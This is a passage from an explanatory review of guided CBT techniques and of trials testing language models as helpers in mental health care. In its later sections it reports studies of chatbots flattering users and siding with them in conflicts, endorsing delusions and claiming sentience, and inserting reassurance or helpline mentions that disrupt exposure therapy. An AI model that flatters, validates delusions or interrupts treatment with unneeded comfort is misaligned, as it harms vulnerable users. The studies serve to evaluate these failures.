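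Lay counsellors can do this work too. *Psychological and social interventions for mental health issues and disorders* describes an Indonesian trial with 314 depressed adults, in which lay counsellors supported an eight-week online course of behavioural activation with feedback and reminders. People who took the course ended up less depressed than those who only read educational material online, and the advantage lasted six months.

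### The Stockholm trial of AI feedback

An LLM can read homework and reply within seconds, so it might give the same guidance at far lower cost. Hlynsson and colleagues tested this at Stockholm University with 263 adults who had social anxiety. Everyone except a waitlist group took the same nine-week online course, based on a Swedish self-help book. The course covered unhelpful thoughts, exposure, attention to oneself and planning for setbacks.

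Four of the six groups also received written feedback about once a week. For two of them, an OpenAI model drafted the feedback and a licensed psychologist checked it. For the other two, the feedback came from 13 therapists, ten of whom were psychology students near the end of their clinical training. The researchers told half of the people receiving each kind of feedback its true source and told the other half that it came from the other source. This let them separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of what people believed about its source.

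The table combines the groups that had the same kind of feedback. The social anxiety scale runs from 0 to 68.

| Group | People assigned | Scored at the end | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course with AI feedback | 88 | 48 | 39.9 | 28.2 |
| Course with human feedback | 88 | 48 | 40.4 | 24.2 |
| Course without feedback | 44 | 20 | 39.5 | 24.4 |
| Waitlist | 43 | 37 | 42.7 | 40.0 |

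The final averages differ by 4 points in favour of human feedback, but almost half of the people in both groups had stopped answering by then. The main analysis, which also used the weekly scores of those who dropped out, estimated a difference of 1.15 points in favour of human feedback (d = 0.10), with a 95% interval from 3.6 points in favour of AI to 5.9 in favour of humans. The researchers had decided beforehand that AI feedback would count as non-inferior if it was at most 3.3 points worse. Because the interval extends past that limit, they could not conclude that AI feedback was non-inferior. A further analysis gave a 79% probability that the difference was too small to matter, 17% that AI was meaningfully worse and 4% that it was meaningfully better.

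The written course seems to account for most of the improvement in both groups. People who took it, with or without feedback, ended 13.6 points below the waitlist (d = 1.23). Those who had feedback ended about 1 point worse than those who had none, with an interval from 4.7 points better to 6.6 worse. The expected benefit of guidance in the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Can artificial intelligence provide effective feedback in online therapy for social anxiety?* (2026), was 0.46 standard deviations, or about 5 points. That is just outside the interval, although fewer than half of the people without feedback gave a final score.

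This makes the nearly equal results for AI and human feedback hard to interpret. If feedback added little to this course, poor feedback would have worked about as well as excellent feedback. To show that AI can replace a human guide, researchers need to test it in a course where a human guide clearly helps.

Comparing the course with a waitlist also makes it look very effective. In *Safety and Efficacy of Modular Digital Psychotherapy for Social Anxiety*, people using a web programme with no therapist improved by 12.9 points on the same scale, about as much as in Stockholm. But the control group in that trial improved by 7.5 points, so the effect size was only 0.42.

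In Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026), 74% of participants found the course more credible before treatment when they imagined feedback from a human. Being told later whether the feedback came from AI or a human made no detectable difference to their symptoms or to how they rated the therapeutic alliance. Many weren't convinced by what they were told, so this was a weak test of whether belief matters. Some people who received AI feedback wrote back that nobody had ever understood them so well, but some users of ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, felt understood too.

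The trial stopped early, with 263 of a planned 480 people. The researchers registered it only in April 2026, as recruitment was ending. One of them, Per Carlbring, had received fees from OpenAI in the previous three years.

### What to hand over, and under what supervision

For depression, a lay counsellor can deliver a whole treatment if it is as clearly defined as behavioural activation or problem-solving therapy. A program can present the explanation and exercises, send reminders and track symptoms. It can also draft feedback for a professional to check, although Lamm (2026) found that AI drafts in online CBT were sometimes generic and challenged patients too little. The Stockholm trial excluded people with severe depression or a significant risk of suicide, so its results don't support leaving these patients with a program. Trials of stand-alone chatbots are needed to establish what software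 can do without anyone checking it.

Supervision in Goa began with a test that counsellors had to pass before joining the trial. Other people then listened to a random sample of their conversations with patients. Counsellors could extend treatment if a patient's scores stayed high and the patient hadn't become more active, and could refer patients to a specialist if they didn't respond. Serious events such as suicide attempts and hospital admissions affected 4% of patients both with and without counselling, but with about 245 people in each group, the trial could have missed a rare harm. It also didn't test which parts of the supervision kept patients safe.

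A developer can copy most of this, but more users require more checking. When health services in India expanded the programme, they asked each counsellor to carry only two to four patients at a time, according to *Scaling up the task-sharing of psychological therapies*. Reviewing 10% of conversations, the share that raters in Goa heard, would mean reading 10,000 a week for a chatbot that holds 100,000.

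The psychologist in Stockholm checked every AI message and changed none, which is encouraging but doesn't show that checking is unnecessary. If there were 600 messages, for example, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.5% (three divided by 600, a standard approximation for the upper limit). At that rate, a service sending a million messages would send about 5,000 bad ones. A reviewer who never finds anything to change may also start to read less carefully, so a developer should occasionally insert a draft with a known mistake to see whether the reviewer catches it.

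## Choosing a technique and carrying it out

A helper can use a sketch of someone's feedback loop to help choose which technique to try. The table matches five techniques from CBT to the link each one is meant to break. Language models can explain all five, but they are least reliable when a technique requires someone to stay uncomfortable.

| Technique | Link it should break | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
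| Behavioural activation | Low mood leads to doing less | The person has dropped things they used to enjoy or value |
| Exposure | Fear leads to avoidance or precautions | The feared thing is safe enough to face |
| Cognitive restructuring | An event leads to a bleak or frightening conclusion | The conclusion is doubtful and the person can check it |
| Problem solving | A practical problem leads to worry and delay | The problem is real and the person can change part of it |
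| Behavioural treatment of insomnia | Bad nights lead to more time lying awake in bed | The person allows enough time for sleep but sleeps badly |

More than one row can fit the same person. The woman who stopped seeing her friends after losing her job does much less than she used to and also expects them to look down on her. Arranging to meet one friend is a sensible start, because it gets her out and tests that expectation.

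### Behavioural activation

The person first keeps a diary of what they do and how they feel. The helper goes through it with them, looking for activities that went with a better mood and for things the person values but has stopped doing. Together they choose one, make it small enough for the person to manage on a bad day, and set a time. The person does it whatever their mood, then reviews it with the helper.

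This invented conversation shows how the planning might go with the woman who lost her job.

| Helper | Her reply | Why the helper asks this |
|---|---|---|
| "Thursday was your best day this week. What happened?" | "I walked to the library. I nearly didn't go." | Her own diary is better evidence for her than a theory about activity and mood. |
| "What did you do on Thursdays when you were working?" | "Pub quiz with Amira and the others. I can't face that. They'll ask about work." | The helper is looking for something she has dropped. Her prediction can wait, so the helper doesn't argue with it. |
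| "The whole group sounds like a lot. What would be a smaller version?" | "Coffee with Amira, maybe. She's easy." | She chooses the task, and it is small enough for a bad day. |
| "When could you ask her, and what might get in the way?" | "Tonight. Money, though. And I'll probably feel awful and put it off." | A plan she can't afford would fail and leave her feeling worse. |
| "Could it be a walk? And if you feel awful at seven, could you text her anyway?" | "I suppose so. It's only a text." | The plan no longer depends on her feeling like it, which is the link the technique should break. |
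| "If she can't come, what will you do instead?" | "Go to the library again." | Without a second plan, she might take a refusal as proof that nobody wants to see her. |

A helper can easily get this wrong by giving the person a list of cheerful activities they never cared about. Some activities are also a form of avoidance. If she spends the evening cleaning the kitchen to avoid texting Amira, she has been active but hasn't broken the loop.

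### Exposure

The person writes down what they fear will happen, lists situations from slightly to very frightening, and starts with one of the easier ones. They decide beforehand how long to stay, leave out their usual precautions, and afterwards compare what they feared with what happened. The woman who panicked in the cinema might start with a short film in an aisle seat and later sit in the middle of a row. She doesn't have to feel calm by the end, since people who stop while still afraid seem to improve about as much as those who stay until they calm down.

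People who panic can also bring on the sensations deliberately, for example by running upstairs until their heart pounds (interoceptive exposure). *Dismantling cognitive-behaviour therapy for panic disorder* (Pompoli, Furukawa and colleagues, 2018) lists this as a possible component of CBT for panic, along with facing real situations, relaxation, breathing retraining and work on thoughts.

Prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress, applies the same idea to a memory. The patient retells the trauma as if it were happening now (imaginal exposure), while the therapist says little beyond asking how distressed they are. Afterwards, the two discuss what the experience means. The patient learns that remembering isn't dangerous and that they can bear the distress.

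Helpers can spoil exposure by making it comfortable. If someone keeps telling the cinema patient that her heart is fine, she may conclude that the reassurance got her through the film. A breathing exercise can become a precaution in the same way.

### Cognitive restructuring

The person writes down one thought and rates how strongly they believe it. They list the evidence for and against it, write a more balanced alternative, and rate the first thought again. The woman might start 80% sure that her friends will think she is a failure. Then she remembers that Amira lost a job last year and kept her friends. Her alternative might be "some of them won't know what to say", which is less bleak and still believable.

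The helper's questions should lead her to the alternative thought. If the helper supplies it, she may defend the old thought, or agree politely without changing her mind. The technique also fails when the old thought is true, and someone who ruminates can keep brooding over the list of evidence.

### Problem solving

Here the helper accepts that the problem is real. The person breaks it into parts, sets one concrete, achievable goal, lists possible solutions, compares their advantages and disadvantages, then picks one and tries it. The man who owed two months' rent did this with his landlord.

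Problem solving doesn't suit worries that no action can settle, such as whether one might fall ill in ten years, because trying to solve them just produces more worry. Helpers also undermine problem solving when they offer their own solution too early, which counsellors noticed chatbots doing with difficult clients.

### The behavioural treatment of insomnia

The person records their sleep every morning for a week or two. Their sleep efficiency is the time they spend asleep divided by the time they spend in bed. Someone who sleeps for 6 of the 9 hours they spend in bed has an efficiency of 67%. They then limit their time in bed to about 6 hours, and typically add 15 minutes a week once their efficiency is above 85 or 90%. They also use the bed only for sleep, get up if they lie awake, and rise at the same time every day.

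Software is well suited to calculating sleep windows. *Gender Differences in Usage and Subjective Appreciation* describes an online programme for wildfire evacuees that used their sleep diaries to calculate a new window each week.

People often feel worse at first because they are short of sleep, and someone who expects quick relief may give up in the first week unless the helper has warned them. Besides past mania, the helper should ask about driving, dangerous machinery and epilepsy, because a tired driver can kill someone and sleep loss can trigger seizures.

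### Which parts of CBT matter

*A component analysis of cognitive-behavioral treatment for depression* (Jacobson, Dobson and colleagues, 1996) tested which parts of CBT relieve depression. The study randomly assigned 150 outpatients with major depression to one of three treatments: behavioural activation alone, behavioural activation with work on automatic thoughts (the quick negative thoughts that come up during the day), or the full treatment, which also addressed deeper beliefs about oneself.

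*Are the parts as good as the whole* reported no clear difference between the three groups. Jacobson and his colleagues later wrote that activation alone had also been as effective as the full treatment at preventing relapse over two years.

This made behavioural activation popular as a treatment in its own right, but the trial was too small to show that the rest of CBT adds nothing. With about 50 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.56 or more, over twice the smallest difference that would matter to patients. In *Looking at the components of treatment for depression*, Rehm (2009) argues that the results don't necessarily mean that activation is the essential component, because no group worked only on thoughts, and such a group might have done equally well. A later trial suggested that activation was better than cognitive therapy for severe depression,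 but in *Is Behavioral Activation (BA) More Effective than Cognitive Therapy (CT)*, Lorenzo-Luaces and Dobson (2019) note that nobody had replicated this finding.

A component network meta-analysis estimates the effect of each part of a treatment by comparing many trials of different packages. If a package of activation and restructuring beats a waitlist by 5 points, and restructuring alone beats it by 3, the model attributes the other 2 points to activation. *Dismantling, optimising and personalising internet cognitive-behavioural therapy for depression*, by Furukawa, Suganuma and colleagues, applied this method to online CBT. It found that behavioural activation was the most effective component. There was only suggestive evidence for problem solving and insomnia treatment, and no strong support for cognitive restructuring. Relaxation may have made treatment less effective. The method's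 weakness is that trials of different packages also differ in other ways.

### The RESiLIENT trial

*Cognitive behavioral therapy skills via a smartphone app for subthreshold depression* (Furukawa, Tajika and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial called RESiLIENT that tested the skills directly. The analysis covered 3,936 adults in Japan with mostly mild symptoms, averaging 8.1 on the PHQ-9, whom the app had randomly assigned to 12 groups. Nine groups learned one or two skills without a therapist. The skills were four of the techniques above (not exposure) and assertion training, in which people practise saying what they want without hurting others.

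The other three groups were controls. One waited six weeks for treatment, another got general health information, and the third (self-check) filled in the PHQ-9 every week and received encouraging emails.

The researchers combined the groups into four factorial trials, each testing two skills at once. The table shows how much PHQ-9 scores fell over six weeks in the trial of activation and restructuring.

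| | Without restructuring | With restructuring |
|---|---|---|
| Without activation | 0.65 (waiting) | 2.48 |
| With activation | 2.86 | 2.82 |

The researchers estimated the effect of activation by comparing the bottom row with the top one. Scores fell by an average of 2.84 with activation and 1.57 without it, a difference of about 1.3 points, or 0.38 standard deviations. Comparing the columns gives the effect of restructuring. Every participant counts towards both estimates, so the trial needs fewer people than two separate trials would.

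Activation beat waiting by 2.2 points, but adding it to restructuring brought only another 0.3 points. The researchers explain that all the active groups also got weekly questionnaires, encouraging emails and the expectation of feeling better, and adding a second skill doesn't add those benefits again. They therefore also estimated what each skill added beyond the self-check. The table gives both sets of effect sizes for depression.

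| Skill | Factorial estimate, week 6 | Beyond the self-check, week 6 | Beyond the self-check, week 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural activation | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Cognitive restructuring | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Problem solving | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Assertion training | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Treatment of insomnia | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.34 |

Every skill helped slightly, improving PHQ-9 scores at week 6 by about half a point to one point more than the self-check did. Each single skill looked two to three times as effective when compared with a waitlist as when compared with the self-check, so a developer who tests an app only against a waitlist may be measuring mostly the effect of reminders and attention.

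The trial doesn't reliably rank the skills for depression. The best and worst single skills differed by 0.45 points at week 6, which could be due to chance. The skills differed more clearly in their effects on sleep. Only the groups that learned the insomnia treatment slept better than people who got health information. This is a reason to choose a technique that targets the person's main problem rather than the one with the best average effect.

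The benefits lasted to week 26, although by then most people opened the app for only a few minutes a month. The researchers take this as a sign that people had learned the skills and no longer needed the app. Kyoto University's *A study examining the 1-year preventive effect of smartphone-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy* (2026) reports that the app can also prevent major depression over a year. The trial excluded people already in treatment, and the results may not carry over to more severe depression.

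### How well language models carry out CBT

The RESiLIENT app taught fixed lessons, but an LLM generates each reply during the conversation, so researchers also need to check whether it is delivering CBT. In *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues had 65 university students with mild to moderate distress each talk with a chatbot for 30 minutes. A second model tracked the time and the conversation, and prompted the chatbot to move from getting acquainted to understanding the problem, then to trying a technique, and finally to closing the session.

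Trained graduate students rated the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which has a maximum score of 66 and a competence threshold of 40. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the chatbot scored at least 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human practitioners in earlier studies. The human average is barely above the threshold, so many human sessions presumably fall below it too.

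| Human studies used for comparison | Number | Chatbot compared with humans (d) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | −0.30 |
| High quality | 6 | −0.08 (could be chance) |
| Medium quality | 5 | +0.52 |

The overall human lead must therefore come mostly from the weaker studies. The comparison is loose anyway, because the raters knew they were reading a chatbot's work and the human therapists may have had harder clients than mildly distressed students.

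The chatbot did better than humans at warmth and collaboration, but worse at finding the person's key beliefs, helping them reach their own conclusions, and adapting the technique to them. The Debrief's *AI Therapists* describes a similar weakness across 137 sessions, in which AI counsellors often gave generic CBT advice instead of responding to the person's circumstances. Psychiatric News (2025) similarly reports that 19% of reviewers thought an older model, ChatGPT-3.5, understood a patient's inner reality, compared with 36% for a human therapist. Models are therefore probably safer to use for a sleep diary or a problem-solving worksheet than for cognitive restructuring, where the helper has to find the right thought before questioning it.

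### When comforting replies interrupt exposure

Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, gave four LLMs 250 moments from artificial prolonged exposure sessions. Three other LLMs judged whether each reply was appropriate and whether it followed the treatment. One of the judges, GPT-5.4, had also classed 175 of the moments as close to a crisis. The last column of the table covers all 250 moments, and the other columns cover only those 175. Scores run from 0 to 1.

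| Model | Acknowledged distress | Appropriate | Followed the treatment | Replies containing "you are safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 42% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 37% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 2% |

An empathy rating would not have revealed the problem, since three of the models acknowledged distress every time. In one example, a patient recalls being frozen in a crashed car, facing oncoming traffic. The reference answer just asks for a distress rating, but Qwen told the patient that they were safe in the room and should take a slow breath. Drawing attention back to the present like this (grounding) was the most common mistake. Gemini sometimes treated the memory as a current emergency, and told someone recalling a hostage-taking to follow the instructions of the authorities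 at the scene. The judges also flagged 274 cases in which a model inserted mentions of helplines or emergency services, only two of them from Sonnet.

Suhas and colleagues blame reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce the kinds of replies people prefer. People usually like replies that comfort someone in distress and mention a helpline. During exposure, such a reply brings relief but prevents learning, as the cinema patient's walk to the exit does.

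This is plausible, but the researchers didn't compare the same model before and after safety training, so they can't show that the training caused the mistakes. No clinician checked the scores either, and the judges disagreed a lot. On average, GPT-5.4 scored the replies 0.90 for appropriateness, while Opus 4.6 gave them 0.52.

The most dramatic result is the least well supported. At "imminent risk", appropriateness fell to between 0.22 and 0.33 for three of the models, but only six moments were at this level. One was the hostage memory, so the low scores may partly reflect confusion between past and present rather than poor replies to someone in danger now. The paper also gives two different scores for Sonnet at this level, 0.72 and 0.33.

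All four models did well in a second test, which used 146 cognitive restructuring exercises. The researchers then added distressing statements, such as a mention of self-harm, to 29 ordinary exercises. The judges found safety messages in 31% of Sonnet's results, up from under 1%, and GPT-OSS completed only 71% of the exercises, down from 92%. Qwen and Gemini barely changed, although they had often interrupted exposure. Suhas and colleagues say the same failure appears in both treatments, but these results suggest the failure depends on the model and the task.

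### The case for cautious replies

Sonnet's "interference" in the second test often looks like good practice. Sonnet acknowledged that the person had mentioned hurting themselves, did the exercise, and then checked on their safety, as many clinicians would want a helper to do. Qwen and Gemini scored almost perfectly on this measure because they added no safety message.

A general-purpose chatbot also can't see the user's surroundings. Someone who describes a man with a gun in the present tense may be practising exposure, writing fiction or hiding from him in a cupboard. If one such message in 200 came from a real emergency, interrupting the other 199 people could be worth it. A therapist has usually assessed the patient beforehand and can see if they lose touch with the present. Grounding makes sense when that happens.

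Few developers have shown that their tools are safe enough to relax these precautions. Suhas and colleagues cite a review in which only 18% of studies of tools for clients had a procedure for detecting acute risk, and 16% checked for harmful replies. They also cite simulations in which 34% of conversations with character chatbots left artificial users measurably worse, though artificial users are a poor substitute for patients. In the University of Minnesota's *New research shows AI chatbots should not replace your therapist*, a researcher who worked on separate experiments concludes that chatbots are not safe replacements for therapists.

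A purpose-built tool can avoid some of the conflict by asking, before an exercise starts, whether the person is safe, where they are, and whether the event is over. During the exercise it can hold back comfort unless something suggests present danger, and it can check on the person afterwards. Retelling a trauma should still be done with a trained therapist until trials show that software can guide it safely. For an everyday fear such as lifts, the person can plan the exposure with a chatbot and then put the phone away before stepping in, so the chatbot can't interrupt or become another precaution.

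## Avoiding replies that make the loop stronger

Help can strengthen a feedback loop, for example when a soothing reply stops exposure from working. People did this to each other long before chatbots existed. Chatbots add to the risk because developers train them partly on what users like, and because users can return to the same worry at any hour, as often as they want.

### Human help that backfired

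In the 1990s, people who had just been through an accident, an assault or a disaster often received psychological debriefing. In a single session, a counsellor encouraged them to go over the event and their feelings about it, and explained that their reactions were normal. Rose, Bisson and colleagues (2002), in *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, reviewed 15 trials, most of them of poor quality. Debriefing didn't prevent PTSD or reduce distress. In one trial, debriefed people had 2.5 times the odds of PTSD a year later (95% interval 1.24 to 5.09), which would raise a PTSD rate of 10% to about 22%. The reviewers called for an end to compulsory debriefing.

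The harm may take years to show. *Psychological debriefing for road traffic accident victims* (2000) reports on people who had been randomly assigned to debriefing or no treatment after a crash. Three years later, the debriefed group had more psychiatric symptoms and more anxiety about travelling. According to NEJM Clinician, the session lasted only an hour, and the researchers followed up only 61 of the original 106 people. *Leveraging the Single-Session Intervention approach to address psychological distress* also reports that harm was more likely to appear in the trials with the longest follow-up.

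Most people recover from a trauma without treatment, and *Treatment of posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* suggests that going over it repeatedly may interfere with this recovery. If so, debriefing fed a loop in which distress leads people to dwell on the event, which causes more distress. In prolonged exposure, people also retell a trauma, but over many sessions and as a treatment for PTSD they already have. *Revisiting the debriefing debate*, a meta-analysis of debriefing after trauma at work, found no consistent benefit overall, though four of the controlled studies it included found a benefit and one found harm.

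Friends can strengthen a loop by repeatedly going over a problem together, which the American psychologist Amanda Rose named co-rumination. She found that girls who did this more felt closer to their friends but also became more depressed and anxious over time. Low mood leads to another long talk, which brings the friends closer but leaves the problem unsolved. A developer who measured only closeness would count these friendships as a success and miss the harm.

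Reassurance seeking is a loop of doubt and relief. Someone who fears their partner is angry asks whether they are, hears "no", and feels better for an hour. They never learn that they could have tolerated the doubt, so they ask again when it returns. The partner may eventually become irritated, which seems to confirm the fear.

By common estimates, 5 to 10% of therapy clients also finish treatment worse than they started, though therapy doesn't cause all of this. In trials for depression, Cuijpers's team found that people in therapy were less than half as likely to get worse as people in control groups. A treatment that helps on average can still harm some people.

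### How approval turns into flattery

A helper who wants to be liked may avoid telling a client anything unwelcome. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can give a chatbot the same tendency, because it rewards replies human raters prefer. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) explains that raters, like everyone else, tend to favour comforting conclusions and information that fits what they already believe. The model therefore learns to validate people, whether or not that helps them in the long run.

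A slight preference among raters can have a large effect. In a common, simplified description of this training, the highest-scoring model satisfies

new odds = old odds × (raters' odds)^(1/β)

The odds compare a flattering reply with a frank one, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Suppose the two replies were equally likely at first, and raters chose the flattering one 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. With β = 0.1, the new odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model would flatter people 98% of the time. Real training doesn't reach this theoretical optimum, and developers can reward frankness separately, but a mild bias in the ratings can still produce a strong bias in the model.

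Trying to make a model kinder can have similar effects. Dohnány and colleagues describe a study in which training chatbots to give more empathetic replies also made them more likely to give false information, promote conspiracy theories and confirm users' mistakes.

### What flattering advice does to a conflict

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, used 11,587 messages of three kinds to measure how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. For general requests for advice, the models endorsed the action far more often than people, who did so 39% of the time. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, although the community had judged each of these posters to be in the wrong. They endorsed 47% of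 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

The paper's headline claim is that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. This probably means 49 percentage points, because the three results (48, 51 and 47) average about 49.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined a conflict where most people would think they were wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the difference, on scales from 1 to 7, between people who got sycophantic replies and people who got critical ones.

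| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In the live conversation, sycophancy reduced participants' willingness to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour by about 10%. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

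People also rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the chatbot more, and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Neither a warm tone nor knowing that a reply came from AI made a clear difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. A developer can't fix sycophancy by making a chatbot sound colder or labeling its replies as AI, because the effect comes from what the replies endorse.

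The experiments can't separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism. They had no neutral group, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. They also mainly measured what people intended to do, straight after one conversation. But the study describes a plausible loop in which someone falls out with a friend, hears that they were right, doesn't apologise, and has one fewer person to talk to the next time. In the toy model, a flattering listener raises g.

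### When user and chatbot reinforce each other's beliefs

In "Technological folie à deux", Dohnány and colleagues argue that a similar loop can strengthen a delusion, a false belief that someone holds despite strong evidence against it. Suppose a man suspects that his coworkers are plotting against him. He describes a meeting that stopped when he walked in, and the chatbot agrees that this is suspicious. That agreement looks like an independent opinion, so his next message is more certain. The chatbot generates each reply from the whole conversation, which contains more and more talk of a plot, so its replies become more certain too. *Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and reinforce it in each other.

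The researchers simulated this with two copies of GPT-4o-mini. One played an employee with varying degrees of paranoia whose team hadn't invited them to lunch. The other played a chatbot with one of six styles, from encouraging the suspicion to asking questions about it. They ran 300 conversations of ten turns each, and another copy of the model rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10.

Paranoia in each side's messages predicted paranoia in the other's next message. The coefficient was 0.45 from user to chatbot and 0.37 from chatbot to user, after accounting for each side's tendency to repeat itself. If these coefficients are in scale points, one extra point of paranoia from the user returns through the chatbot as only about 0.17 points (0.45 × 0.37). The effect would fade over repeated exchanges unless each side's paranoia also carried over from its own earlier messages.

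The simulation shows this model can pick up paranoia from a conversation and return it. It can't show that people do the same, since a language model played the person and some of the chatbots were instructed to encourage paranoia. Dohnány and colleagues describe much of their account as speculative. They expect the risk to be higher for people with psychosis, who tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, and for isolated people, who have fewer chances to hear another view.

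### Whether chatbots cause psychosis

A person with psychosis loses touch with reality, for example by hearing voices or developing delusions. Journalists have described people who became delusional during long conversations with chatbots, including some who later went into hospital, killed themselves or attacked others. Lawsuits have followed. Two of the psychiatrists who wrote *Technological folie à deux* have seen similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis or mania in British clinics.

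Such cases can't show how often chatbots cause psychosis, because some users would have become psychotic anyway. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in 2025. A typical estimate is that 25 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, about 175,000 of those users would develop one each year even if chatbots had no effect, and many of them would have talked to a chatbot about their new beliefs. Heavy chatbot use before an episode can also be an early symptom rather than a cause, since someone who is becoming manic may sleep less and spend the night typing.

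A chatbot could start an illness, bring it on earlier, make it worse, or only supply the subject of a delusion. Healthcare Digital's *Are AI Chatbots Making Mental Health Crises Worse?* quotes Thomas Pollak, a psychiatrist at King's College London, as saying that psychiatric disorders rarely come out of nowhere, but that chatbot use could be a "precipitating factor".

Transcripts provide strong evidence that chatbots can elaborate a user's delusion and argue against the user's doubts about it. Nobody yet knows how many people this makes ill who would otherwise have stayed well. To find out, researchers would have to follow a large group, recording chatbot use and early symptoms often enough to see which increased first. Developers can test whether a tool endorses delusions without waiting for that answer.

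### Replaying real delusional conversations

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built such a test from the chat logs of 18 people who reported delusions or other psychological harm linked to chatbot use. Most of the original replies came from GPT-4o. The researchers selected 589 conversation excerpts, usually about 20 messages long, containing behaviour such as endorsing a delusion, claiming to be conscious or expressing romantic interest.

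The researchers then had a newer model reply to every user message in each stretch. Each time, the model saw the original conversation up to that message, without its own earlier replies. The researchers scored each reply.

Another model, GPT-5.1, rated each reply from 0 to 10 on how clearly it showed a particular behaviour. Replies above a cutoff counted as showing the behaviour, and the final score is the percentage of replies that showed it. In earlier checks, this kind of rating matched the majority of human raters about 78% of the time.

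The share of delusion-linked replies fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o to 15.6% for GPT-5.4. These replies cover four behaviours. Most of those from GPT-5.4 discussed metaphysical themes, which isn't always harmful, and only 1.2% of its replies endorsed a delusion. The table shows two of the four behaviours and the share of replies that discouraged self-harm in conversations where the user had expressed suicidal thoughts.

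| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Misrepresented itself as sentient | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 81.1% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 18.1% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.9% | 5.7% |

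Newer models weren't always better. GPT-4o did worse on delusions than the older GPT-4 Turbo. A model that rarely gives harmful replies may still fail to give protective ones. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, rarely endorsed delusions but almost never discouraged self-harm.

Some of the replies show how a chatbot can take away a user's chance to break the loop. One user noticed that a memory involving a car had never happened, and wondered whether something had implanted it. A Grok model praised the user's clarity and said the memory was a vision placed there to produce the right feelings, turning evidence against the story into support for it. When another user wrote that they had set out to make the chatbot feel things, GPT-5.4 replied "that may be the most important thing anyone has said to me". Its smaller version, GPT-5.4 Mini, explained that it didn't have feelings.

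Longer conversations made several results worse. GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies with the usual history, and in 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages. Across the behaviours they tested, each extra 100 messages raised the rates of delusion-linked replies by about 4 percentage points and relationship-building replies by about 6. These increases held after the researchers accounted for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way.

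The self-harm figures come from only 40 conversation excerpts from six people. The longer test could use only conversations with enough earlier messages, so some of the increase may be due to differences between those conversations and the others. Each reply also received its own score, so a reply that followed up on an earlier safety check could still count as a failure.

The scores probably don't match how often these products behave this way in everyday use. The researchers deliberately chose bad conversations, and a safer model might have kept them from getting that bad. On the other hand, GPT-4o gave delusion-linked replies less often in the test (50.3%) than the original chatbots had (86.2%). Choosing the worst original replies explains part of that gap, but memory features and hidden instructions in the real products may also have made them riskier. Moore and colleagues warn that a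 good score doesn't make a model clinically safe.

Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports on a separate test that points to the same weakness. Mpathic, a Seattle company, tested six leading models with clinicians. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation. Developers have released newer models since these tests, so anyone choosing a model would need to rerun the replay on the current version, including long histories.

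### An audit with simulated users

DelusionEval covers the problems of 18 people. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) tested a wider range by having an LLM play the user. It combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as agreement with a belief, reassurance or help with a risky plan. For each of the 30 combinations, the simulated user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, which gave 810 conversations of up to ten turns. A second LLM rated how concerning each reply was, from 1 to 10.

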